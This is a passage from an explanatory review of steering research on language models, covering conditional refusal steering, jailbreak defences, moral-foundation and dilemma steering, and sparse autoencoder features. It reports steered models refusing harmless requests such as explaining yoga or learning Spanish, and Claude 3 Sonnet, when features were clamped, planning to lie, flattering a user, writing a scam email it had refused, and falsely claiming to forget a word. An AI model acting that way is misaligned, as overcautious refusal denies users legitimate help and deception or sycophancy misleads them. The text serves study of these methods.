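Adding a refusal vector to every input is a poor safeguard, because the model then refuses ordinary users as well. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by pairing an ordinary refusal vector with a condition vector, which determines whether the refusal vector is applied.

They made the condition vector by contrasting 4,050 machine-written harmful requests, covering 45 categories of harm, with ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. When a prompt arrives, the method measures how closely the model's activation at a chosen layer aligns with the condition vector and compares the result with a threshold. If the prompt falls on the harmful side, the method adds the refusal vector at every step of the reply. Otherwise it adds nothing. The check happens only once, on the prompt, so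 it adds little computation. A search over the training data picks the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that counts as harmful.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 new harmful requests and 500 new harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful and harmless requests that four of the models refused. The other three followed the same pattern.

| Model | Unsteered: harmful | Unsteered: harmless | Vector on every input: harmful | Vector on every input: harmless | Conditional: harmful | Conditional: harmless |
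|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 2.2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 1.0 | 98.0 | 91.8 | 83.3 | 2.4 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 0.6 | 77.1 | 46.0 | 69.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 3.0 | 84.4 | 80.6 | 86.7 | 3.2 |

When the vector was applied to every input, the models refused almost as many harmless requests as harmful ones, except for Danube, on which the vector had a weaker effect. Applying it only when the condition was met removed nearly all the refusals of harmless requests and kept most of the refusals of harmful ones. For reference, Lee and colleagues also tested two models with standard safety training, which refused 76% and 88% of the same harmful requests and 2% and 3% of the harmless ones. Conditional steering brought models with weak safeguards to about the same refusal rates without retraining.

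However, the harmless requests in this test were easy to tell from the harmful ones. They came from the same dataset as the harmless examples used to build the condition vector, and few of them would sound dangerous. A harder test would use harmless questions that look harmful, such as those in XSTest, a benchmark that measures mistaken refusals.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, ran such tests on a method that has no threshold. They replace the fixed refusal vector r with one that depends on the activation h:

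h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the strength, and Δ is a matrix fitted in advance so that Δh is close to zero for ordinary requests and close to r for harmful ones. For example, suppose that each activation has two numbers and that the second is always zero for ordinary requests, such as (4, 0) and (6, 0). A harmful request has the activation (5, 2). If Δh is half the second number times r, it is zero for the ordinary requests and r for the harmful one. For a borderline request at (5, 1), Δh is half of r, whereas a threshold would apply all of r or none of it.

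In practice, activations from ordinary requests vary at least a little in almost every direction. Sheng and colleagues therefore find the directions in which these activations are closest to zero and treat them as zero there. They let the matrix respond only to those directions, then fit it to harmful requests. The method can work only to the extent that harmful requests differ from ordinary ones in those directions.

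The AlphaSteer paper tested its steering method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B against seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Each attack used 100 harmful questions, and GPT-4o judged whether the model had withstood it. Llama withstood 48% of the attacks without steering and 92% with AlphaSteer. Qwen went from 21% to 97%, and Gemma from 25% to 98%. The steered models still answered nearly as many of XSTest's safe questions as before (91.2% against 92.4% for Llama), and their scores on maths tests stayed within three points of their unsteered scores.

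Adding the same refusal vector to every input gave an even higher defence rate, between 99% and 100%, but Llama's rate of answering safe questions fell from 92.4% to 4.0% and Gemma's from 82.0% to 6.0%. Qwen's rate fell only to 71.6%, but its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%, and counting refusals would have missed most of that damage.

Sheng and colleagues also tested the conditional method of Lee and colleagues. With it, Llama answered 90.0% of the safe questions, but none of the three models solved any of the maths problems. Sheng and colleagues attribute the maths failures to the condition wrongly classifying the problems as malicious and triggering refusals. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because Lee and colleagues warn that the method is very sensitive to its settings and needs a different range of thresholds for each model. Still, a condition fitted on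 general instructions can fail on a kind of ordinary request missing from the fitting data, and AlphaSteer's matrix could fail in the same way.

The seven attacks used to test AlphaSteer all predate it, so the experiment does not show how well it would work against an attack designed to defeat it. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether it works on larger models or on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The gap on reasoning models may be serious, since *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought disrupts simple steering of refusal.

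### Declining and concern for harm

Lee and colleagues made their refusal vector from 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Explain dark matter", paired with typical openings of a refusal or of a helpful reply. The vector therefore represents refusing harmless questions and contains almost nothing about harm. It worked on harmful requests because the condition vector triggered it on those requests.

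An operator can use the same refusal vector to make a model refuse other kinds of request. Lee and colleagues made models refuse requests for legal opinions, and made them refuse everything outside a single subject, as the owner of a health assistant might want. If the operator reverses the comparison with the threshold, the model refuses harmless requests, and the steering no longer makes it more likely to refuse harmful ones. The people who choose the condition therefore decide what counts as harmful.

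The reasons a steered model gives for refusing are not evidence of concern either. Gemma warned about yoga because a vector made it refuse, and it then gave a reason that sounded like one of its usual refusals. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), steering through sparse autoencoder features made Gemma 2 9B refuse 16% of 50 harmless questions, while random features caused no refusals in 150 attempts. The model refused to explain how to learn Spanish, saying that learning a language is "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Steering had made the model refuse in cautious language, which a reader who saw only the transcript might mistake for caution.

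The harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues is the best candidate for something closer to concern, because it changed the model's stated judgement of a request. But adding it made that judgement worse, since the model began calling harmless requests harmful. A fixed vector pushes every judgement the same way, so it probably can't make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Recognising danger is also different from caring about it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that in GPT-OSS, about 85% of the harm direction lies outside the part of the activation space the paper identifies with moral foundations, broad kinds of moral concern such as care and fairness. The overlap is larger in OLMo-3, so the relation between harm and morality may depend on how developers train a model.

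All these experiments score whether a model refuses a request or what verdict it gives on one. They don't score what it does after agreeing to help, such as whether it leaves out a dangerous step, warns the user, or avoids doing damage while carrying out a task on a computer. A model concerned about harm would differ from an indifferent one mostly in those cases. Researchers can control whether a model refuses, in many models and by several methods. The evidence that they can control its concern for harm is much weaker, and comes mainly from three small models answering a question with two permitted replies.

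## Moral questionnaires, dilemmas and text games

Researchers have tested moral steering by scoring models' answers to psychologists' questionnaires, their judgements about dilemmas and their choices in text games. Questionnaires are the easiest of these to run but the least informative about what a model would do.

### Questionnaire scores

Most of the questionnaire work uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral judgements into five kinds of concern, called foundations. Care is about protecting the vulnerable, fairness about cooperation and cheating, loyalty about standing by one's group, authority about respecting hierarchy, and sanctity (or purity) about avoiding degradation. The theory, which comes from psychology, groups care and fairness as concerns for individuals, and the other three as concerns that bind groups together. People rate statements, and their ratings give a score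 for each foundation.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, made a vector for each moral foundation in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. With a language model's help and human review, they wrote about 200 one-sentence scenes of wrongdoing per foundation, such as a girl smirking when a stranger drops a phone on a train. Each vector is the difference between the mean activation for these scenes and the mean for similar scenes in which someone only breaks a social convention.

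They tested the vectors on a separate questionnaire with a five-point scale. They added the vector at the last token of the prompt and averaged the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each digit. This makes the score very sensitive. If steering raises the probability of a 5 from 60% to 70%, with the rest on 4, the score rises from 4.6 to 4.7, although the most likely answer is still 5.

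Yu and colleagues tried each vector at seven strengths, from minus to plus 20% of the typical activation length at the layer, and fitted a line to the scores. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a push of length 1 raised the care score by 0.239 points, fairness by 0.191, sanctity by 0.187, loyalty by 0.081 and authority by 0.041. They suggest that chat training makes obedience and helpfulness part of the model's ordinary norms, so subtracting the scenes about convention also removes much of what the authority and loyalty vectors should contain.

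They also steered with the sum of the ten sparse autoencoder features most similar to each foundation's vector. An earlier version of the paper, which covered two models, gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as 0.523 for care, 0.301 for loyalty and 0.234 for authority. Across the four models in the later version, the feature sums had steeper slopes than the whole-foundation vectors in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation. Part of the advantage may come from the feature sums disturbing the model more. At the largest strengths, the feature sum lowered this Llama model's general knowledge score by about 3.4 points, while the whole-foundation vector lowered it by 0.6 or less.

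The slopes probably overstate the vectors' effects. For each foundation, Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the steepest positive slope among those where a line fitted well, and they used the same questionnaire to choose the layer and to measure its slope. Searching every layer gives even a meaningless vector many chances to raise the score, so a fair control would run the same search with random vectors.

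Yu and colleagues partly avoided this problem in a second experiment by keeping the chosen layer fixed and using other questionnaires. They subtracted the authority scenes from the care scenes to get a vector that should push toward care. Psychologists would expect this to raise scores for values such as benevolence on a standard personal-values questionnaire, and to lower scores for values such as tradition and conformity. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (76%), compared with about half expected by chance.

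That count overstates the evidence. One of the six outcomes is the average of two others, and some results counted as correct are tiny, such as a slope of 0.001. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the line for conformity implies a drop of about a quarter of a point at the greatest strength. In Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, nothing moved appreciably. A question about political views moved in the expected direction in only 4 of 14 models. The vectors seem to have some effect beyond the questionnaire used to select them, but it varies a lot between models.

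### Spill-over between foundations

Each slope covers only the foundation its vector targets, so the slopes don't show whether the other four scores also moved. A loyalty vector would probably change the authority score too, because the activations for loyalty and authority scenes were hard to tell apart in all 14 models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they differed by only 0.07 standard deviations along the direction that separated them best, compared with 0.82 for sanctity and authority.

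Andersen and Dichas (2026) measured the spill-over directly and compared steering with prompting in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*. They gave a Norwegian questionnaire to six open models and compared their scores with those of 1,282 Norwegians. Each foundation has six questions and a score from 6 to 36. The questionnaire also has two control questions that any attentive person should answer predictably.

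Three of the six models failed the control questions. Their average scores were still close to the Norwegian ones, because they gave much the same answer to every question. An experimenter who compared only averages would have judged these three the most humanlike.

Prompts worked well on the three models that passed. One prompt told the model that it cared most about protecting individuals, and another that it cared most about community, institutions and tradition. Switching between the two moved the foundations in the expected directions by a combined 20 to 33 points, out of a possible 60. A third prompt described an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent with moderate moral views, without mentioning any foundation. It cut the models' distance from the Norwegian average by 44%, 62% and 77%, on a measure that gives less weight to differences along which people vary widely.

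Each steering vector came from one pair of Norwegian sentences. Andersen and Dichas added the vectors at layer 15 with a coefficient of 5. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 E4B, the model that kept the most variation between foundations.

| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Distance from Norwegians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
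| Loyalty vector added | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Loyalty vector subtracted | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Individual-centred vector added | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 8.34 |
| Group-centred vector added | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 | 8.65 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | |

Adding the loyalty vector raised loyalty by 5.7 points, but it raised authority by more than 8. Subtracting the vector raised loyalty slightly instead of lowering it. Both adding and subtracting it lowered care and fairness, as one would expect if the vector mainly flattened the differences between moral foundations.

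The other two vectors did worse. The individual-centred vector lowered care and fairness and raised the three group foundations, the opposite of what its name implies, while the group-centred one lowered all five scores. In Qwen3 8B and 14B, the loyalty vector left the five scores within 0.13 points of one another, so the profile was almost flat.

A single summary number, such as the distance in the last column, can be misleading. Subtracting the loyalty vector produced the profile closest to the Norwegian one, although it did not lower loyalty. Gemma's unsteered scores for care and fairness were far above the human average, so almost any change that flattened the profile would have reduced the distance.

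The comparison puts steering at a disadvantage. Andersen and Dichas used one pair of sentences and one layer, and chose the coefficient by testing NorMistral 7B, a model that failed the control questions. Yu and colleagues used hundreds of scenes, searched the layers and scaled the strength to each model. The Norwegian results are decent evidence that a hastily made vector works less well than a short prompt, but they can't show that moral foundations are impossible to steer separately.

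The questionnaire results also depend on the direction of the rating scale. Qwen3 8B passed the control questions when 1 meant "strongly disagree", but only 30% of the time when the scale was reversed. Adding the Norwegian persona to the prompt raised that to about 98%. The persona seems to have affected both whether the model was answering the questions at all and what it answered. In both studies, the researchers also asked each question in isolation and read the model's probabilities for a single digit. A model that rates compassion more highly on such a test has not had to give up anything for it, and might treat people exactly as before.

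### Reasons and verdicts in dilemmas

Dilemmas come closer to a decision than questionnaires do because the model has to judge a particular act. Steering might change the model's verdict, only its reasons, or only its wording, and few experiments measure more than one of these.

Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, gave several models a set of moral dilemmas. The proprietary models mostly gave utilitarian answers, while the open ones leaned toward values-based ethics. Tlaie also introduced a variant of activation steering and reports that it reliably moved one model toward different ethical schools, though a test on one model can't show how general the effect is.

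Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, tried to set a model's balance between utilitarianism (judging by consequences) and deontology (judging by duties). Their two-stage method begins by locating the parts of the model involved in these judgements, rather than with a steering vector. In each layer, they looked for attention heads whose output predicted both kinds of moral judgement. Among the feed-forward units, which process the activation after the heads have added to it, they then picked out those that push the output toward the word "utilitarianism" or "deontology". Where the two frameworks shared heads but used different units, they blocked the signal from the heads to the units of the unwanted framework.

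The researchers tested this on 495 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They compared the probabilities that the next word after "From a" in the model's answer would be "utilitarianism" or "deontology". The table gives the probability of "utilitarianism" as a percentage of the two combined.

| Model | Unedited | Deontology blocked | Utilitarianism blocked |
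|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 62 | 84 | 20 |
| Vicuna 7B | 81 | 61 | 15 |
| Yi 1.5 6B Chat | 58 | 89 | 16 |

Blocking deontology should have made Vicuna more utilitarian, but it made the model less so. Yuan and colleagues understate this when they describe Vicuna's response as milder than that of the other models.

The second stage lets an operator ask for a mixture. From the activations of the blocked models, Yuan and colleagues computed a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d at each edited layer. If the operator wants a utilitarian weight of p, the method makes the smallest change to the activation h that satisfies

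k(d − u)·h′ = ln((1 − p)/p)

where h′ is the new activation and k is a scaling constant. Suppose that k = 1, u = (1, 0), d = (0, 1) and h = (3, 1). The activation reads 3 on the utilitarian direction and 1 on the deontological one. For an even balance the right-hand side is zero, so the two readings must match, and the smallest change that achieves this gives h′ = (2, 2). For a utilitarian weight of 80%, the readings must differ by about 1.39, and h′ is roughly (2.69, 1.31). Unlike the push from a fixed vector, this edit depends on how far the activation already leans.

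On Llama 2, the results were close to the targets, at about 72% for a target of 70% and about 41% for a target of 40%. When the researchers stated the same weights in the prompt instead, the results were too extreme, at about 91% for the 70% target and 10% for the 40% target. Results on Vicuna were less accurate, with an error of almost 14 points at a target of 80%, but still more accurate than prompting over most of the range.

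The method controls the next word impressively well, but the test is partly circular. The method selects units that promote the names of the two frameworks, and the score is the probability of those names. A model could begin "From a utilitarian perspective" and still condemn the same person for the same reason as before. Yuan and colleagues also report results on a second set of dilemmas and a human evaluation that supports the method, but the accuracy figures measure which framework the model names and don't show whether its verdict changed.

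In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) measured models' verdicts on dilemmas by asking two questions about each one. The first was whether the act was acceptable given a stated social rule, and the second was whether it was acceptable given its effects on the people involved. Shi trained a probe to tell the two kinds of question apart and used its weights as a direction, then trained a second probe to separate acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. The two directions were almost independent in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Separating them matters because a vector that only makes a model more lenient would also change its answers to moral questions.

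Shi then steered Qwen 2.5 7B by adding a vector along the first direction, about 14% as long as the activation, and compared the logits for words like "acceptable" and "yes" with those for their opposites. The difference shifted by 0.6 to 2.9 on average, depending on the type of question. A shift of 2 multiplies the odds of "acceptable" by about seven. At a slightly lower strength, the direction produced a shift of 1.72, while two random vectors produced 0.78 and 0.64. The direction therefore has more than twice the effect of a random disturbance of the same size, though that disturbance alone accounts for a good part of the movement.

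The actual verdicts changed only a little. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 65.0%, or nine more correct answers out of 240. Eight of the nine came from the 60 questions about consequences where the right answer was "acceptable". The unsteered model got most of those questions wrong.

Shi also wrote ten pairs of questions, each pair about a single scenario in which the rule and the consequences pointed to opposite verdicts. Steering corrected errors on the questions about rules and left the verdicts on consequences unchanged. This is the most useful of Shi's tests because a general shift toward leniency would have changed both sets of answers, but ten pairs are too few to rule out such a shift.

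The direction may not represent a way of reasoning, since two results suggest that it depends heavily on how a question is phrased. On 32 questions that Shi wrote in new words, the probe identified the kind of question 59% of the time, while a simple keyword search did so 75% of the time. The probe's accuracy also fell to chance on one source of dilemmas in which both kinds of question opened with nearly identical phrases. Shi accepts much of this and claims only that the model responds differently to two ways of being asked.

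A changed verdict is therefore weak evidence of why it changed. If a vector named after consequences makes a model excuse a white lie, the model may have weighed the benefits, become more agreeable, or raised the probability of the word "acceptable". In one test, Kantian and utilitarian vectors were interchangeable. To show that the reason changed, an experiment needs many more cases like Shi's ten pairs, where the named reason and competing reasons lead to different answers, and should also score the model's explanation.

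### Conduct in text games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark tests what a model does when bad behaviour is rewarded. It uses interactive stories in which the model reads a scene, chooses from a menu of actions and earns a reward when it reaches a goal. Its creators found that agents trained only to win were the most successful and the least ethical, according to *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems. GPT-4 faced a sharp trade-off between behaving well and reaching its goals.

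Zou and colleagues used representation engineering to target immorality and power-seeking in Llama 2 Chat models of several sizes. As they had for honesty, they trained extra weights to reproduce the effect of a vector. They averaged the scores for reward, immorality and power over 30 test games. Steering toward immorality and power-seeking raised the scores for both, and steering away lowered them.

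The reward a model earns matters as much as its immorality score, because the immoral option often wins in these games and a model that plays badly will also do less harm. An experimenter can call a steered model more ethical only if it behaves more morally than an unsteered one that earns about the same reward. Pushing the model toward immorality also made it act more immorally, which damage to its ability would not easily explain, so an edit that works in both directions is affecting the choice of action in some way.

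Zou and colleagues also measured the immorality and power-seeking directions in an uncensored 33-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. Both readings rose on text about threatening children with a gun. That act involves both immorality and power-seeking, so the example can't show that the two directions represent different things. An experiment in which the two scores rise and fall together can't show this either.

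The games test decisions over a whole story, which neither a questionnaire nor a single dilemma does. They are still fiction, though, and the possible actions are written out in advance. As with the steered impostors in Among Us, an edit could lower the immorality score simply by making the model worse at staying in its role. Steering might also make the model avoid options with violent wording. Researchers could check this by rewriting the menus so that the harmful action sounds mild and the harmless one sounds brutal. If the model still avoided the harmful action, it would be responding to the action's effects in the story.

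## Steering with sparse autoencoder features

In the experiments so far, a researcher usually chose a value, wrote examples of it and computed a vector from them. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces a large dictionary of directions, or features, before anyone names a concept. Researchers then search the dictionary for features that seem to stand for honesty, deception or refusal. Yu and colleagues combined such features to steer moral foundations, and developers also use them to audit new models.

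### From activations to labelled features

An SAE is a small network that reads a language model's activation h at one layer and tries to rebuild it as a sum of a few directions:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a feature's direction, each f is that feature's non-negative strength on the current token, and b is a constant. There are usually many more features than entries in h, so each feature can specialise.

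Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ, which favours an accurate copy, plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which favours using few features. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features on each token. Neither training method accounts for what a feature means to a person or how it affects the model's output.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic released in March 2024. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the SAEs' reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The features may therefore miss as much as a third of what the model computes at that layer. In the largest SAE, about 65%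 of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features.

A new feature is identified only by a number. To label it, researchers look at the passages that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common, or have another language model do so. If nearly all the passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge, they label the feature "Golden Gate Bridge." For each of four features, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well roughly 1,000 activations fit the feature's label. The strongest activations fit well and the weaker ones less well.

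That test shows whether the concept is present when the feature is active. It is harder to test whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, and Templeton and colleagues found no rigorous way to do it at scale. An "honesty" feature could activate only on honest text and still be inactive on most of it.

### Clamping a feature

To steer with a feature, an experimenter fixes, or "clamps", its strength at a chosen value on every token and leaves the other features unchanged. Suppose the activation is h = (5, 2) and the SAE reconstructs it from two features, one with direction (1, 0) and strength 4, and another, labelled "honesty", with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 1. The reconstruction is (4.6, 0.8), which leaves an error of (0.4, 1.2) when subtracted from h.

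If the honesty feature's maximum strength on the SAE's training text was 2, clamping it to five times that maximum sets it to 10. The copy becomes (4, 0) + (6, 8) = (10, 8). The experimenter then adds back the error, which is the part of the activation the SAE missed, and the activation becomes (10.4, 9.2).

Adding 9 × (0.6, 0.8) to the original activation gives the same result, because 9 is the difference between the clamped strength and the current one. Clamping is therefore vector addition with a coefficient that varies by token. If the feature already had a strength of 10 on a token, clamping would leave that token's activation unchanged. An experimenter can also add a fixed multiple of the feature's direction, using it as an ordinary steering vector.

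Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features beyond the maximum activation they had seen in the training text before the output changed in an interesting way. They suspect this is because related features normally rise together, while steering raises only one. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

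### Detecting a concept and producing it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses one set of weights to decide when a feature is active and another to set the direction that the feature adds to the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations. The feature's label describes only when it is active. Steering uses the direction, and the effect depends on what later layers do with it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) notes that the context in which a feature activates is not guaranteed to match its effect on the output.

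A feature labeled "deception" might be active on many kinds of text about lying, including confessions, spy novels, warnings about fraud and philosophy lectures. Turning it up might make a model lie, talk about lying, accuse the user of lying or take extra care to tell the truth. Any of these behaviors would fit the label.

A feature may contribute to the opposite of the behaviour it detects. When a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its reply was one that activates on text about drugs, theft, violence and abuse. Someone trying to reduce harmful answers might have turned this feature down, although here it was helping the model refuse. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn that a model might use features for dangerous AI when it explains that its developers trained it to be harmless.

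### Deception and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues searched for features related to safety by running prompts about a topic through the model and inspecting the features that became active. They often excluded features that were also active on contrasting prompts. Among others, they found features for secrecy, betrayal after gaining someone's trust, biding one's time, flattery and scam emails. They then clamped some of these features on single prompts.

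| Feature | Strength, as a multiple of its maximum | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, in its private reasoning, to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a request for a million dollars that it had refused to write |
| Gender bias awareness | 5 | Favoured "she" for a nurse and explained that most nurses have been women |
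| Internal conflict | 2 | Admitted that it could not forget a word it had claimed to forget |

In the example most relevant to honesty, Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word. Without steering, it claimed it had, which its design makes impossible. They found a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas that was active just before this reply. Clamping that feature made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

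Few researchers would have thought to build a contrast vector for "internal conflict", so the example is a good argument for searching a dictionary of features. It is weak evidence about honesty, though, because it is only one prompt and the model may have been playing along with a request rather than deceiving anyone. Increasing the honesty feature corrected one false statement, but nobody measured whether it reduced lying across many questions or what else it changed.

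Templeton and colleagues also compared features with contrast vectors in seven cases where steering with a feature had worked. They built each vector from the one or two examples that would have been enough to find the feature. The vectors worked about as well as the features for gender bias and agreement, but failed for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and methamphetamine.

This comparison is biased toward the features, because all seven cases were ones in which the feature had already succeeded, and contrast vectors usually come from dozens or hundreds of examples. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that vectors might do as well or better with more data, and that they have not shown that any feature is useful for safety.

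### A test of 29 features on social bias

Five months later, Anthropic tested steering on benchmarks instead of single prompts. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features, most of them related to bias, discrimination or politics. They measured ability with two tests of general and medical knowledge. They measured bias with two sets of questions, one about nine kinds of social bias and one about abortion and immigration.

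For all 29 features, steering factors between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on knowledge test scores, but scores fell sharply outside that range. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how the model's text changed when it was asked to complete a sentence about a nurse. With the gender bias awareness feature at 5, the model discussed women in nursing, but at 12 it ignored the request and rambled about men in elementary teaching.

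Within the usable range, steering some features had the effects their labels suggest. Raising the feature for multiple perspectives and balance from 0 to 5 reduced the model's age bias score by 17% and its disability bias score by 7%, without lowering its accuracy on the bias questions. Raising the pro-life feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points.

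Raising the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, although its label might lead a reader to expect a decrease. Anthropic suggests that the model overemphasised gender in its answers, and notes that a label gives a feature's topic but not the direction of its effect. The word "awareness" in the label came from passages about how many nurses and professors are women.

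The same feature increased the age bias score by 13%, more than it increased the gender bias score. The pro-life feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs from native workers raised it by only 3.9.

Prompts had similar side effects. The researchers wrote five system prompts about abortion, from strongly supporting abortion rights to strongly opposing them. Across the five, the share of anti-abortion answers varied between 13% and 83%, and the share of anti-immigration answers between 16% and 51%. The off-target change was half the size of the intended one, compared with slightly less than half for the pro-life feature. Political opinions tend to go together in the text that models learn from, so perhaps neither prompting nor feature steering can separate them fully. Anthropic found neither method clearly better.

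The 29 features included one for harmlessness and one for refusal. But the tests covered bias, political opinions and knowledge, so they can't show whether the harmlessness feature made the model less harmful.

### Refusal features and what they cost

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used SAE features to steer refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already gone through extensive safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on layer 6 of the model. They then asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on two or more tokens. They clamped these features to a strength of 12 on 250 questions and kept the one that raised refusals of harmful requests most consistently.

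This method uses no labels because it selects a feature by its effect on refusals. The steering strengths here are in the SAE's own units, so a strength of 12 does not mean 12 times the feature's maximum activation.

The table compares the feature with a system prompt that advised the model to consider safety before answering. WildGuard, like XSTest, contains harmful and harmless requests. Crescendo is an attack that leads the model toward a harmful answer over several turns, and the table gives its average success rate over five topics. All numbers are percentages.

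| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, WildGuard | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmful requests refused, XSTest | 90.5 | 96.5 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Harmless requests refused, WildGuard | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
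| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Steering with the feature made the model much safer on WildGuard and against attacks. But at a strength of 10, the refusal rate for harmless WildGuard requests rose by almost 35 percentage points, slightly more than the rate for harmful ones. At a strength of 12, the model refused two thirds of the harmless requests, and its maths score fell by more than half.

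The test scores fell because steering damaged the model's ability to answer. Excessive refusal doesn't explain the drop, since O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the model refused a benchmark question. They suggest that the features behind refusal may be more closely tied to general ability than researchers had assumed. But clamping any feature this high at such an early layer might do similar damage. Clamping an unrelated feature at the same strength would help distinguish between the two explanations.

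The system prompt worked better against Crescendo than the feature did at either strength, and it kept the model's scores on knowledge and maths. It was worse at making the model refuse harmful WildGuard requests, and it made the model refuse more of the harmless XSTest questions. An operator worried only about single harmful requests might choose the feature, but the drawbacks for everyone else who uses the model would be hard to accept.

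The choice of layer may have made the results worse. O'Brien and colleagues picked layer 6 because the SAE had by far the lowest training loss there. Low training loss doesn't guarantee that a single feature at that layer controls refusal cleanly, and in Llama 2 7B Chat the refusal vector worked best about twice as deep in the model.

### AxBench and the choice of feature

None of these experiments compared SAEs with a wide range of other methods on the same task. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, does so on two Gemma 2 models. It takes its concepts from the labels of a public SAE's features, and most are topics or kinds of text rather than values. For each concept, a judge model gives the steered answers three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. It is zero if any rating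 is zero, so a method can't score well by forcing the concept into nonsensical text.

Prompting scored highest, above fine-tuning and every steering method. The SAE features scored lower than simple differences of means, even though the concepts tested came from the SAE's own labels. This result is the main reason for doubting that SAEs are useful for steering. It is indirect evidence about steering values, since a method that is poor at making a model write about a topic might still be good at making it honest, though there is no particular reason to expect that.

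One defence of SAEs is that the benchmark tested the wrong features. If a label describes only what activates a feature, searching by label will often find a feature that detects a concept but doesn't produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes. They scored features on both properties and found that few scored highly on both. When they discarded the features with little effect on output, steering improved by a factor of two to three and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

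*Steering LLMs?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by relabelling the features with a different procedure than the one behind the public labels. With the new labels, SAE steering performed on par with AxBench's LoRA baseline, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. This closes the gap with simpler steering vectors but not with prompting, which had also beaten fine-tuning in the original comparison. The paper claims only that SAEs live up to the early enthusiasm "to an extent".

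Both results suggest that many of the SAE's features were better than their labels. They also mean that researchers have to steer with a feature and observe the result before trusting it. *CorrSteer* (2025) automates part of this. It selects the features whose strength during generation correlates with success on a task, then intervenes on them to check that they cause the success. This raised the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 3.3%, a modest gain but a rare case of steering improving general ability.

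### Designing a vector from many features

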